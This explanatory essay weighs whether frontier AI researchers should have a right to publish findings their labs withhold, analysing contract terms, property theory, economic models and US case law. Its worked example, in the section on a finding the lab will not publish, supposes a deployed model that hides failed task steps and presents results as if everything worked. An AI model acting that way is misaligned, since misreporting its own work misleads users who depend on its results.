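# Property Rights, Freedom of Contract and Publication Rights for AI Researchers

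## What AI researchers sign and what a publication right would change

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable AI models. Their researchers know things about these models that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how the company trained a model and what went wrong in internal tests. The company largely decides whether the public ever reads about it. When they join, researchers typically sign contracts that give the employer ownership of their inventions and forbid them to disclose what they learn at work. Some also promise not to criticise the company, in certain cases for life.

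A publication right would move part of that decision to the researcher. It is any legal or contractual entitlement to make findings public without the employer's consent. Whistleblower protection, by contrast, mainly shields people who report a problem to an authority. Under the Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January, employees are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not tell the company first. The same policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct. So an OpenAI researcher with a worrying result can take it to the California Attorney General but has no general right to publish it in a journal.

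AI researchers sign several different promises, and a publication right could cancel one and leave the others in force. Calling them all "an NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) obscures the differences. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, a news item from November 2026, uses that label for a clause at Google DeepMind that bars criticism, which is a separate promise from non-disclosure.

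### The separate promises

An invention assignment transfers an employee's inventions to the employer, usually in broad terms. One template, *Confidentiality & Invention-Assignment Agreement*, covers inventions, ideas and concepts from the whole period of employment, including those made with other people, if they relate to the company's actual or anticipated business or research. A template from another publisher, OpenAgreements' *Employee IP and Inventions Assignment Agreement*, excludes whatever employees develop entirely in their own time without the company's equipment or information. Both templates are typical of such agreements, but neither is a lab's own form. Broad wording does not settle every dispute, because US courts have also been considering when the inventor had the idea, as Cohen (2025) noted in *Employee–Employer Intellectual Property Disputes*.

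An assignment deals with title. It makes the company the owner of, say, a new training method, and on its own it does not stop the researcher from describing that method to anyone. (Patent holders own inventions that anybody can read about.)

The confidentiality agreement stops the researcher from talking. It is a promise not to disclose non-public information, whether or not that information is a trade secret. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer, whom the company accuses of copying its secrets before leaving for OpenAI, sets out the form that every xAI employee must sign. The form defines confidential information to include trade secrets, inventions, ideas, know-how, "any other work product" and non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. OpenAI's definition has been at least as broad. The release that OpenAI (2024) drew up for departing staff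 counted policies, staffing and "philosophies" as proprietary information.

xAI's employees promise not to disclose, use or publish any of this, during the job or after it, unless their work requires it or an officer of the company expressly authorises it. They also agree in advance that an actual or threatened breach would do the company irreparable injury, and that it may seek an injunction (a court order forbidding the act) without putting up the security that courts often ask for. For a would-be author this matters a good deal. The company need not wait for the paper to appear and then sue for damages; it can ask a court to stop the paper.

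The same wording leads to prepublication review. If nothing confidential may be published without an officer's permission, someone at the company has to read drafts and decide whether to grant it. Reviewers can approve a paper, change it or reject it. The xAI wording does not limit the grounds for refusal to trade secrets, so a reviewer could block a paper because it would help a rival or embarrass the company. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern that the findings could reveal trade secrets.

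A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even truthfully and from public information. A former employee bound by one could break it by posting that the company's latest public safety report lacks substance. Staff at Google DeepMind in London have been fighting such a clause. Some of their contracts bar them from criticising Google even after they leave, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The article relays a Washington Post report based on one employment contract and interviews with two current employees. That is little evidence for estimating how many people the clause binds, but Google has not disputed that the clause exists. Google said it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed the terms for new hires. Existing contracts remain unchanged, according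 to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many of the people bound by these contracts signed as a condition of getting the job.

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares or similar units that vest over time. Vested equity is the part the employee has already earned under the terms of the grant. The sums can be large. xAI states that the engineer it sued, one of its first 20 or so, sold about $7 million of company stock less than a year and a half after joining. A company can tie equity to a separate promise of silence, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release containing a non-disparagement clause if they wanted to keep their vested units.

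### Three classes of information

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders sorts information into categories that make these promises easier to compare. He was commenting on a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for freedom to speak about risks. His narrowest category is trade secrets and other intellectual property, which he defines as information about how internal systems work that another organisation could use to replicate them, harming the company's competitive position. Confidential information includes all of that and anything else non-public about the company, such as internal discussions and safety measures that give it no edge over rivals. Public information, and personal opinions that reveal nothing confidential, fall outside both categories.

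The region between the two circles is the important one. Saunders gives the example of a company whose staff openly tell each other that they do not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee who repeated this outside the company would reveal nothing about how the technology works but would still breach a typical confidentiality agreement.

Companies sometimes describe their rules as if trade secrets were the only information employees must keep confidential. When OpenAI (2026) announced its revised policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it said confidentiality agreements still prohibit for current and former employees, apart from legally protected disclosures. The policy itself also prohibits unauthorised disclosure of other confidential information, but a reader of the announcement could conclude that employees may disclose anything short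 of a trade secret.

The boundary of the inner circle is debatable. The law usually defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Saunders uses a narrower definition, under which the information must also help someone rebuild the system. xAI takes a broader view and asserts that trade secrets protect nearly all of its developments, including model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), training data, tuning methods and system prompts.

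The table sets the promises against the three classes.

| What the researcher agrees to | Trade secrets | Other confidential information | Public information and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention assignment | Gives the company title to inventions | Gives the company title to some work product | No effect |
| Confidentiality agreement | Bars disclosure | Bars disclosure | No effect |
| Prepublication review | Author needs permission | Author needs permission | Depends on company policy |
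| Non-disparagement clause | Bars criticism | Bars criticism | Bars criticism, even if true |
| Equity terms on leaving | Add a financial penalty if tied to confidentiality | Add a financial penalty if tied to confidentiality | Add a financial penalty if tied to non-disparagement |

Under the OpenAgreements template, information stops being confidential if it becomes public without a breach by the employee. If an outsider independently makes and publishes the same finding, the employee may then discuss it, unless a non-disparagement clause is also in force.

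### Three strengths of publication right

People can mean different things by a publication right, the most modest being a right to criticise using public information. This would void non-disparagement clauses and any equity terms that enforce them, but leave confidentiality agreements untouched. The "Right to Warn" letter asks for this in its first principle. Google's change for new DeepMind staff partly grants this right, at least after they leave.

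A right to publish findings with trade secrets removed goes further, because it limits the confidentiality agreement. The company could still protect its trade secrets but would lose control over most of the rest. Prepublication review could survive in a much narrower form, in which a reviewer could remove a passage that would help a rival rebuild the system but could not reject a paper for making the company look bad. If the company alone decides what counts as a trade secret, and takes xAI's view that nearly everything does, the right would protect very little. The right as defined here covers findings of any kind, while a similar principle in the letter covers only risk-related concerns, which Saunders defines as arguments that a system is causing harm now or could cause it in future.

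The strongest version is a right to publish any risk-related finding, including trade secrets. The letter's requests include something like it only as a fallback. Employees would first use an anonymous process that reaches the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, and they could go public if no adequate process exists or the process has failed. In one of Saunders's examples, an employee reports a concern, gets no response within the 30 days the company promised, and then talks to a reporter while keeping confidential details to a minimum. In his bad example, the employee skips the process and posts a rant containing intellectual property.

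This last right lets researchers disclose more of the company's secrets than the right to publish with secrets removed, but it covers fewer subjects. It doesn't cover the discovery of a cheaper way to train models, for example, if that discovery has no bearing on risk.

### The objection

The main objection in principle to a publication right is that the employer paid for the research, so it owns the findings and may keep them private. Opponents also argue that researchers accepted confidentiality in return for high pay and should keep their word.

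The first sentence is about ownership and the second about consent, and either could be wrong even if the other is right. Even if nobody can own a fact about how a model behaves, a researcher may have promised to keep quiet about it, just as people promise to keep a friend's secret without supposing that the friend owns it. If that promise was not binding, perhaps because the company extracted it under pressure, the company might still own a training method and have a claim against anyone who gave it away. xAI's lawyers made separate claims for breach of the signed agreement and for misappropriation of trade secrets under a federal statute, so a court could dismiss either one and still hear the other.

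The two arguments also differ in strength across the three rights. The company can invoke only consent against a right to criticise from public information, since it can hardly claim to own a former employee's opinion of public facts. It can invoke both consent and ownership against a right to disclose trade secrets. Between these cases, the promise is usually clear but the ownership is doubtful. OpenAI's 2024 release agreement had departing employees agree that all proprietary information was the company's "sole and exclusive property", but calling information property in a contract may only restate the promise in other words.

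### A finding the lab will not publish

Consider a researcher at a frontier lab who studies a model that the lab has already deployed. The researcher finds that the model hides failed steps from its users: when part of a task goes wrong, the model hands over the result as though everything had worked. The researcher writes this up, and the lab declines to publish. The draft contains:

- (a) the general finding;
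- (b) the measurements;
- (c) the training recipe that explains the cause;
- (d) the researcher's opinion of the lab's response.

Part (c) is the easiest to classify. xAI lists tuning methods as trade secrets, and a recipe is also close to a typical case under Saunders's definition, because a rival could use it. Researchers could publish it only if they had the right to publish any risk-related finding.

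The general finding is confidential as long as nobody outside the lab knows it, but it would not help anyone build a copy of the model. It is therefore not a trade secret under Saunders's definition, and a right to publish with secrets removed would let researchers publish it. A lab could correctly reply that a competitor's sales team would want the finding, which is enough to bring it under xAI's catch-all. The same mostly applies to the measurements, though they could need some editing if they revealed, for instance, results for models that the lab has not yet released.

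Although opinions fall outside the confidentiality agreement, the researcher could not state the one in part (d) intelligibly without disclosing the finding and the response to it, neither of which is known outside the lab. A right to criticise only from public information would let the researcher write that AI companies should be franker about their models' failures, but not that this lab knew of one and withheld it.

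At OpenAI the researcher could also escalate the problem, because the company's policy lists misleading outputs that could cause harm as an example of a safety concern staff may raise. Users might not hear about it. If a paper with (a) and (b) were published, they would know to check the model's work. The paper would be less useful to other labs, which might be training the same fault into their own models and would need (c) to find out why.

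## The case that the employer owns research it pays for

The lab that declined to publish the paper on hidden failures paid for almost everything in it. It trained the model, bought the computing time for the tests and employed the researcher who ran them. There are moral and economic arguments that these payments make the findings the lab's property, and a good deal of US law is consistent with that conclusion.

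### Moral arguments for the paymaster

The English philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that labour lets people come to own parts of a world that God gave to everybody in common. People own themselves and therefore their work, so when they pick acorns or catch a fish, they mix something of their own with something unowned and make it theirs, at least if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Section 28 adds that "the Turfs my Servant has cut" become my property, just like the ore I have dug myself, because Locke counts the servant's cutting as part of "the labour that was mine".

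Locke does not explain the master's claim in this passage, but section 85 of the Second Treatise supplies a reason. There he describes a servant as a free person who sells his service for a certain time in return for wages. The master has bought the labour, so he owns what it produces. A lab can make the same argument about a training method that an employee worked out on the lab's time.

Besides the servant passage, the employer has two replies to the objection that Locke's argument favours the researcher, who did the work. The first is that Locke's labourers gather things that nobody owns, while the researcher works on the lab's model with the lab's machines. A joiner who repairs someone's table does not acquire the table. The second is that many other people also contributed labour. When Locke counts the work in a loaf of bread, he includes the people who broke the oxen, dug the iron and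 felled the timber for the plough. A finding about a frontier model likewise depends on the engineers who wrote the training software and the staff who prepared the data, among others. If labour alone conferred title, the researcher who ran the last experiment would hold a small share.

So the objection does not prove that the researcher owns the finding outright, but it does weaken the employer's case somewhat. Locke's master gets the turf because the servant sold the labour, and section 85 limits the master's power to what their contract contains, so an employer who relies on Locke must also take the contract into account. And because a researcher still knows a finding after handing it over, unlike a servant who no longer has the turf, the lab needs a promise from the researcher not to repeat it.

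Robert Nozick gave labour less weight as a basis for ownership. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked why someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea should come to own the sea rather than just lose the juice. He based entitlement on the history of a holding, not on whether the outcome is useful or equal. People are entitled to what they first acquired justly, or received through a just transfer, such as a gift or a sale, from someone who was entitled to it.

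A lab can tell a history of this kind. Investors put in their own money, a willing seller supplied the chips and the researcher accepted a salary. Anyone who wants to take the result away has to find an unjust step in that history. There may be one early on, for example if the lab copied its training text without permission. Nozick also discusses a medical researcher who synthesises a new treatment and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. He thought this wronged nobody, because others could still buy the same chemicals and look for the treatment themselves. A lab that keeps quiet about a cheaper way to train models is in much the same position. Its case is weaker for the hidden failures, because outsiders cannot easily repeat tests on a model when only the lab has the weights and the internal records.

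It also seems fair that whoever bears the losses from failed research should control the research that succeeds. Suppose a lab runs ten projects at $10 million each and nine fail. The researchers on those nine keep their salaries and owe nothing back. The tenth project yields a method worth $150 million. If its researchers could give the method away, the lab would lose the one success that was supposed to pay for the nine failures.

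This is probably the most persuasive of the moral arguments. Because it is about recovering money, it justifies stopping a paper that would give a rival the $150 million method, but it gives the lab much less reason to stop one that would barely affect its returns. Researchers paid partly in shares also bear some of the losses.

In *Who owns a scientist's mind?*, the historian O'Reagan (2018) grants that a company will be more willing to train its staff and fund research if it knows they can't take their ideas elsewhere, which might mean more jobs for scientists. Whether employer control produces more research is a question for economists, and the answer depends on who contributes what.

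### A model of who should own an innovation

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1994) addressed that question in *The Management of Innovation*. In their model, a research unit contributes effort, and a customer (here, the company) contributes money, equipment and information. They can't specify the innovation in a contract because nobody yet knows what it will be, and they can't specify effort because no court could measure how hard the researchers thought. In the simplest version, the two parties can agree beforehand only on who will own any innovation and on an up-front payment.

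Both sides then decide how much to contribute to the project. If it succeeds and the researchers own the innovation, the company has to buy a licence, and the two sides bargain and split the value evenly. If the company owns the innovation, it pays nothing to use it and the researchers get nothing extra.

When the researchers own the result, the company invests too little because it pays the full cost of each extra chip but gets only half the benefit. The researchers also hold back somewhat for the same reason. When the company owns the result, it invests fully, but the researchers do no more than they have to.

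Suppose an innovation is worth $100 million and its chance of success is a√e + b√E, where e is the cost of the researchers' effort and E is the company's spending, both in millions of dollars. This formula is only an illustration; Aghion and Tirole's treatment is more general. Both inputs are equally productive in the "equal" rows (a = b = 0.1), while b is twice a in the "company-heavy" rows (a ≈ 0.063, b ≈ 0.126). Gains are averages over success and failure, after costs, in millions of dollars.

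| Case | Owner | Effort cost | Company spending | Chance of success | Researchers' gain | Company's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Researchers | 6.25 | 6.25 | 50% | 18.75 | 18.75 | 37.5 |
| Equal | Company | 0 | 25 | 50% | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Company-heavy | Researchers | 2.5 | 10 | 50% | 22.5 | 15 | 37.5 |
| Company-heavy | Company | 0 | 40 | 80% | 0 | 40 | 40 |

With equal inputs, the researchers should own the innovation, because the total is then $12.5 million higher. In the company-heavy case, the company should own it. With these functions, company ownership gives the higher total once b² is more than three times a².

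Bargaining power and cash can keep ownership from going where it would produce the most value. Suppose the inputs are equal and the company starts with the bargaining power. Giving up ownership would cost it $6.25 million and bring the researchers $18.75 million, so a payment of $10 million from the researchers to the company would leave both better off. But the research unit in the model has no cash to pay with, so the company keeps the innovation and their combined payoff is smaller than it could have been.

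Lack of cash can leave ownership with the company when it belongs with the researchers, but the opposite mistake does not occur, because the company can pay for the rights. Suppose the inputs are company-heavy and the researchers hold the rights at the outset. Keeping them is worth $22.5 million to the researchers and acquiring them is worth $25 million to the company, so the two will agree on a price in between.

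Kusterer and Schmitz (2017) tested the theory in a laboratory experiment with 576 participants, who played the roles of research unit and customer. As predicted, ownership affected how much people invested and how they divided the revenue. The cash problem was less severe than the theory predicted, because customers were more willing to give up ownership when the two sides could communicate.

At a frontier lab, the company's contribution seems to matter more than the researcher's. The lab supplies computing power, data and existing models that no individual researcher could buy, and much of the research is impossible without them. No researcher, however talented, can study how a frontier model's training went wrong without access to the model. This gives the employer a better argument than "we paid for it". Even researchers who began with full ownership and could bargain as hard as they liked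 would sell it to the lab, because the lab's investment is worth more to both sides than the research effort lost through the sale.

In the model, the researchers' effort falls to zero under company ownership only because they get no other reward. Real labs offer bonuses, promotion and shares, so the model makes company ownership look worse than it is. But its totals count only the company and the researchers, and so leave out any benefit to users from reading the paper. The model also concerns who may exploit an innovation, whereas a publication right would leave ownership with the lab. That right would reduce the lab's incentive to invest only to the extent that publication reduces the $100 million, though for a training recipe it could remove most of that sum.

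Aghion and Tirole also used their theory to explain features of real research contracts. These include trailer clauses, which give an employer rights in inventions people make for some time after they leave, and two doctrines that US courts developed long before the theory existed.

### What US law gives the employer

Copyright is the simplest case. Under the Copyright Act of 1976, something that an employee writes within the scope of the job is a "work made for hire". The employer counts as its author and owns the copyright without any assignment, unless both sides have agreed otherwise in a signed document. The lab therefore owns the copyright in the text, charts and code of a researcher's draft, but copyright protects how the draft expresses a finding, not the finding itself.

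Under patent law, an invention initially belongs to its inventor. The US Supreme Court set out the main rules in *United States v. Dubilier Condenser Corp.* (1933). Francis Dunmore and Percival Lowell worked in the radio section of the Bureau of Standards, a government agency. Their group's job in 1921 was to study radio for aircraft, but the two men became interested in running household receivers on mains current instead of batteries. They solved the problem in the Bureau's laboratory, where their chief let them perfect the devices, and took out patents. The government sued the company that held an exclusive licence, arguing that the inventions were government property.

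The government lost its claim to Dunmore and Lowell's patents in *United States v. Dubilier Condenser Corp.* The Supreme Court explained that an employee hired to make a particular invention must assign the patent to the employer, because "what he is paid to produce belongs to his paymaster". A trial court in the earlier case of *Standard Parts v. Peck* had reasoned that such an employee "is merely doing what he was hired to do". But Dunmore and Lowell had a general research job, and nobody had assigned them the problems their inventions solved. In that situation, the inventor keeps the patent and the employer gets a shop right, which lets it use the invention without paying but not stop others from using it.

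Employers can quote the first half of this ruling with some confidence. A researcher who is hired to find better training methods and finds one is close to the textbook case of someone hired to invent. The second half weighs against the view that paying for research is enough to own it. The government had paid the salaries and supplied the laboratory and materials, but it received only permission to use the result. The Court also distinguished invention from research into how natural laws operate, so the doctrine fits a new training method much better than an observation that a model hides its failed steps.

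In *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011), the US Supreme Court reaffirmed that rights in an invention belong first to the inventor. Mark Holodniy joined Stanford as a research fellow and signed a form agreeing to assign his inventions to the university. Stanford then sent him to a small company, Cetus, to learn a technique for copying DNA. Cetus made him sign a visitor's form saying that he "will assign and do[es] hereby assign" to it whatever he invented as a result of his access to the company. He and Cetus's staff devised a way to measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. Stanford patented the procedure, Roche bought the relevant part of Cetus, and Stanford sued Roche for infringement.

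A lower court decided that Stanford had only a promise of a future transfer, while the words "hereby assign" had immediately transferred the rights to Cetus. The Supreme Court did not review that reading of the forms. It rejected Stanford's other argument, that a federal statute automatically gave universities title to inventions made with federal money. The justices accepted that an autoworker does not own the car he builds at the factory, but said that "patent law has always been different". They also noted an odd consequence of Stanford's position, that a single dollar of federal funding could have been enough to transfer title.

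Justice Breyer, dissenting, asked on behalf of taxpayers, "Why should the public have to pay twice for the same invention?" Employers make the same argument about research they fund. A lab that relies on it should be ready to hear it applied to research that began with a public grant.

In *Stanford University v. Roche Molecular, 131 S.Ct. 2188 (2011)*, written after the ruling, the law firm Taft advised employers to make sure that their agreements say "hereby assigns". At a company that uses this wording, the inventor's original ownership may last no longer than the moment of invention. In the early 1800s, according to O'Reagan, a DuPont chemist who found a better way to make gunpowder would have owned the patent, and his employer would have had a shop right. Judges of the time often refused to enforce clauses that required inventors to sign over their patents. By the early twentieth century,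 courts had largely stopped questioning such agreements.

The employer's legal case is strong in practice, at least for inventions, but it depends heavily on paperwork. Copyright passes to the employer by default. A patent passes if the employee was hired to invent or signed an assignment, and frontier labs usually have a signed assignment.

### An idea in an employee's head

*Alcatel USA, Inc. v. Brown* showed how much an assignment can cover. Evan Brown had worked for about ten years as a programmer in Texas for DSC Communications, later part of Alcatel. He believed he could convert old computer code into modern programming languages automatically, and he said he first had the idea in 1976, long before DSC hired him. He had never written it down at work. He worked out the last pieces on holiday, according to *What Happened After a Court Ruled That Employers "Own Your Brain"* (Blumberg,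 2025).

In 1996 Brown asked DSC to release him from his invention agreement so he could develop the idea. After a year of unsuccessful negotiations, DSC fired him and sued. According to Out-Law's *Telco owns ex-employee's idea, says appeals court*, the company relied on a contract that required him to disclose any invention he conceived or developed during his employment. Brown replied that an unfinished idea was not an invention. However, he had written a letter saying that he had "solved" it. Salon (2004) reports that the letter became evidence that an invention existed and that he had made it while working for the company.

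A Texas court ruled for Alcatel in 2002, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2004. Brown had to disclose the idea in full and pay $332,000 towards the company's legal fees. Lai, a critic whom Salon interviewed, said it was the first time a court had enforced such an agreement over something that did not yet exist.

As a precedent for AI labs, the case supports a broad reading of "ideas and concepts" in an assignment. But Alcatel won because of what Brown had signed, and if his account is right, it had contributed little to the idea except his salary. The result should trouble anyone who defends employer ownership by appealing to Locke's servant or the funder's losses.

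Nine states, including California, Delaware and Washington, have statutes that protect inventions employees make on their own time without the employer's resources, if the inventions are unrelated to the employer's business. An AI researcher in California who writes a gardening app at weekends keeps it, but probably would not keep a better training method thought up on holiday, because it relates to the employer's business.

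Armstrong, Glaeser and colleagues (2025), in *The Assignment of Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used those nine states to study the ruling's effects. They reasoned that it strengthened employers' claims in other states, because courts there could follow it, and left inventors in the nine states unaffected. They compared inventors who worked for the same company in the same year but lived under different rules, before the ruling (2003 and 2004) and after it (2005 and 2006). Their data covered about 183,000 inventors and 171,000 patents and excluded Texas.

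The researchers looked for changes in what economists call hold-up, in which an employee with a valuable idea threatens to take it to a rival unless the employer pays more. Affected inventors became 21 percent less likely to file a patent with a new employer within a year, from a base of about 9 percent. That fits the theory, but the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers dated the change from October 2004, when the Texas Supreme Court turned Brown down. The share of patents that inventors kept for themselves barely changed.

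Affected inventors were also 16 percent less likely to change employers over five years. This figure is less reliable because it compares inventors in different states in 2004, with no earlier period for comparison. The unaffected group includes California, which does not enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, so its inventors would be more mobile anyway. Even if the whole effect is real, it may not be beneficial. O'Reagan thinks the research on job mobility shows that the economy gains more when skilled people can move and take their know-how with them.

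The best evidence for the employer's side comes from patents. After the ruling, affected inventors' patents drew on work from a 3 percent wider range of organisations, and a 5 percent wider range of organisations cited them. Armstrong and colleagues infer that companies with secure rights let their staff work on more general problems because they worry less that a rival will hire away the person who solves them.

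A company that fears poaching has a reason to hide its successes, because rivals can learn from an announcement whom to hire. Affected companies were no more likely than before to ask the patent office to publish an application early, but when they did ask, they asked about 4 percent sooner. So secure ownership may make an employer slightly more open about inventions it has already decided to patent. The data don't cover findings that companies kept secret.

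## The case that well-paid researchers should keep to what they signed

Regardless of who owns the findings, a lab that wants to keep them secret depends largely on the researcher's promise. People who defend that promise argue that the researcher is a capable adult who read the terms, accepted the salary and gave their word, and that the lab then showed them things it shows to few other people.

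### Agreements between competent adults

Nozick thought that people who are entitled to something may trade it on whatever terms they like. He wrote that a state trying to keep everyone's holdings in some approved pattern would have to forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults". On this view, researchers own their time and discretion, so they may sell both.

Critics reply that researchers have no real choice if every lab asks for silence. Nozick answered this kind of objection by imagining twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry. Everyone in each group ranks the other group in the same order. The two most desirable people marry each other, then the next two, until one man and one woman remain, who can marry each other or stay single. The other fifty people narrowed this pair's options, but each had a right to choose a spouse, so Nozick concluded that the last two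 still choose freely. He applied the same reasoning to workers whose alternatives are all poor.

By that test, labs that turn away anyone who insists on publishing have not forced the people who accept their terms. But that conclusion depends on labs having the right to make silence a condition of the job, which supporters of a publication right dispute. Nozick also believed that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, and few defenders of confidentiality agreements would agree with him about that.

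The legal scholar Richard Epstein took a similar position on ordinary employment. His article *In Defense of the Contract at Will* (1984) supports the US rule that either side may end a job at any time for any reason. Epstein considered freedom of contract as much a part of individual liberty as freedom of speech or the freedom to choose a religion. On this view, a researcher who invokes free speech to escape an agreement is setting one liberty against another. He also argued that if employers and workers keep choosing a contract term over many years, it probably suits them both. He wrote that people who are "competent enough to marry, vote, and pray" can protect themselves in everyday business.

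Unconscionability is the doctrine that lets judges refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. In a 1975 article, Epstein argued that judges applying it should look for defects in how the parties reached the agreement, such as fraud, duress or incapacity, and should not reject terms just because they seem harsh. A frontier AI researcher who signed before starting work, with another offer in hand, would have trouble proving any of those defects. One who signed when leaving, to keep equity already earned, has a stronger claim.

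Many of these researchers are also in a far stronger position than the workers Epstein had in mind. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes some of those who have clashed with their companies' leaders as "among the most highly paid and sought-after scientists in the world". The same newsletter says that any deal the labs strike with the government or each other will also have to satisfy their top scientists. According to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. The law lets teenagers walk away from most contracts because their judgement may be poor. Letting this researcher do the same would be rather insulting, and it would also take away the option of making a binding commitment, which the researcher might want.

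The objection that a publication right insults researchers is weaker when the right exists to benefit other people. Building codes stop a rich client and a famous architect from agreeing on a flimsy staircase, and neither is insulted. The $250 million offer is also unusual, and researchers with fewer offers may have had little say over what they signed.

### What the lab does because of the promise

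The lab also acts on the promise, and may give a researcher access to model weights, internal test results and half-finished training methods within days of joining a team. If the researcher then breaks the promise, the lab can close their account but can't take back what they have learned.

If courts stopped enforcing these promises, labs could protect themselves by telling their staff less. They could divide projects so that nobody sees a whole training recipe, and show embarrassing test results only to a few trusted people. In the example of the model that hides failed steps, the researcher probably needed broad access to internal records to find the problem. A strong publication right might therefore leave fewer researchers able to discover anything worth publishing. This is a prediction, but the patent evidence from Armstrong and colleagues gives it some support, since inventors drew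 on a slightly wider range of work after a court ruling strengthened their employers' rights.

Colleagues rely on the promise too. Many of them hold shares, and they may have kept quiet about their own results on the understanding that everyone else would do the same.

The reliance argument is a good defense of trade secrets but a poor defense of a lifelong ban on criticism. A lab would be reckless to share its training recipe without a promise of confidentiality. It does not need a non-disparagement clause to share the recipe, because that clause covers opinions about public facts.

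### Snepp and the CIA

Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and signed an agreement not to publish anything about the agency, during or after his employment, without its prior approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the agency's conduct as South Vietnam fell, without submitting the manuscript. The government sued him, though it did not argue that the book contained classified information.

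Snepp lost anyway. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three, without hearing oral argument, that he had broken his promise and betrayed a position of trust by skipping the review. He had to hand over all his earnings from the book and submit future manuscripts about the agency for review. The majority noted that he had signed voluntarily and did not claim duress.

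A lab could use this ruling against a researcher who posts a paper without sending it to the company's reviewers. The researcher might say that the paper gave away no trade secrets. The lab could reply that it was entitled to check, since an author is not always the best judge of what a rival could learn from a chart.

*Snepp* supports a duty to submit a draft, but it gives much less support to a power to reject one because it would embarrass the employer. The government accepted that Snepp had a right to publish unclassified information, so the CIA's reviewers were supposed to remove secrets and let the rest through. That is close to a right to publish with trade secrets removed. xAI's wording instead lets an officer of the company refuse permission for anything non-public.

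A government employer also differs from a private one, in some ways that help the labs' case and others that weaken it. The First Amendment restricts the government, so the CIA needed a strong reason to review its former officers' writing, but it does not directly restrict a private company's contracts. The CIA did have a strong reason. Its director had testified that foreign sources were ending their work with the agency because of books like Snepp's. A lab's reason is usually commercial, although the theft of model weights could also threaten national security. Elected officials can also, at least in principle, find out what the CIA is withholding and overrule it, whereas a lab's managers answer mainly to its owners.

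Justice Stevens, who dissented, thought that ordinary contract law would not have gone as far as the majority did. Courts traditionally enforced an agreement not to compete only as far as the employer's legitimate interest required, and he saw no reason to enforce Snepp's promise more broadly when the book had revealed no secrets. His point applies more strongly to an AI lab, which cannot justify its restrictions by the need to protect spies.

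### What biologists gave up in order to publish

If researchers dislike silence, jobs that require it should pay more. Economists call this extra pay a compensating differential. Evidence of one would considerably strengthen the lab's case, because a researcher who took extra money to stay quiet could hardly justify keeping it and publishing anyway.

Differences in ability can hide the trade-off. Suppose a star biologist could earn $100,000 at a secretive firm or $80,000 at an open one, while an average biologist could earn $60,000 or $48,000. Each would give up a fifth of their pay to publish. If the star joins the open firm and the average biologist joins the secretive one, a salary survey will show $80,000 at the open firm and $60,000 at the secretive one, which will make it look as though permission to publish comes with higher pay.

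Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, dealt with this problem by comparing different offers to the same person. In 1998 and 1999 he surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research posts, mostly before they started the new job. He heard from 107 people with 223 offers between them. After he dropped jobs outside research and people with only one offer, 66 biologists and 166 offers remained, and 123 of those offers had usable salary data. The average starting salary was about $62,000.

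His regressions use the logarithm of salary, and the table converts the estimates into ordinary percentages. The last row comes from the 2004 version of the study, as Williams (2015) describes it in *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes. The other rows come from the 1999 working paper.

| Offers compared | Pay in jobs that allow publishing | Pay in jobs that bar it |
|---|---|---|
| Different people's offers, pooled | 3% more | 3% less |
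| Offers to the same person | 24% less | 31% more |
| Same person, adjusting for type of employer | 16% less | 20% more |
| Same person, non-academic offers only | 13% less | 15% more |
| Same person, 2004 version with controls | 17% less | 21% more |

Each row gives the same pay gap as a discount and as a premium. A salary of $80,000 is 20 percent below one of $100,000, but $100,000 is 25 percent above $80,000. The working paper's abstract gives the discount for publishing as 25 percent. Quoting that figure as the premium for silence understates the premium, which was about 31 percent in the same comparison.

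The direction of the result is believable, and the switch from the first row to the second is what we would expect if more capable scientists tend to get offers from open firms. The size of the discount is much less certain. About 91 percent of the offers allowed publishing, so the whole estimate depends on the ten or so that barred it. Even in the second row, the usual margin of error runs from about 5 percent to 38 percent. Among non-academic offers, the closest match to a choice between two AI labs, the margin just includes zero.

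Firms that let researchers publish also tend to reward them for it and let them continue their earlier projects. When Stern controlled for these features and access to good equipment, the estimated pay discount for permission alone fell to about 6 percent, and the true figure could easily be zero. His study is better evidence that biologists accept lower pay to work in an open research culture than of how much pay they give up for any single clause.

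His model also shows why a pay gap may not cover the researcher's whole loss. A scientist's wage in it is

w = γb + γ(φβ − α)S,

where S is 1 if the firm allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't. Ability is γ, and b is the basic value of ability to the firm. Publishing is worth γα to the scientist. It is also worth γβ to the firm, because scientists who take part in open research hear about discoveries sooner, and the scientist captures a share φ of that benefit through bargaining. Not every firm sees the benefit. "Why should I let my people publish?" asked one executive whom Stern quotes, who thought the time would be better spent looking for new drugs.

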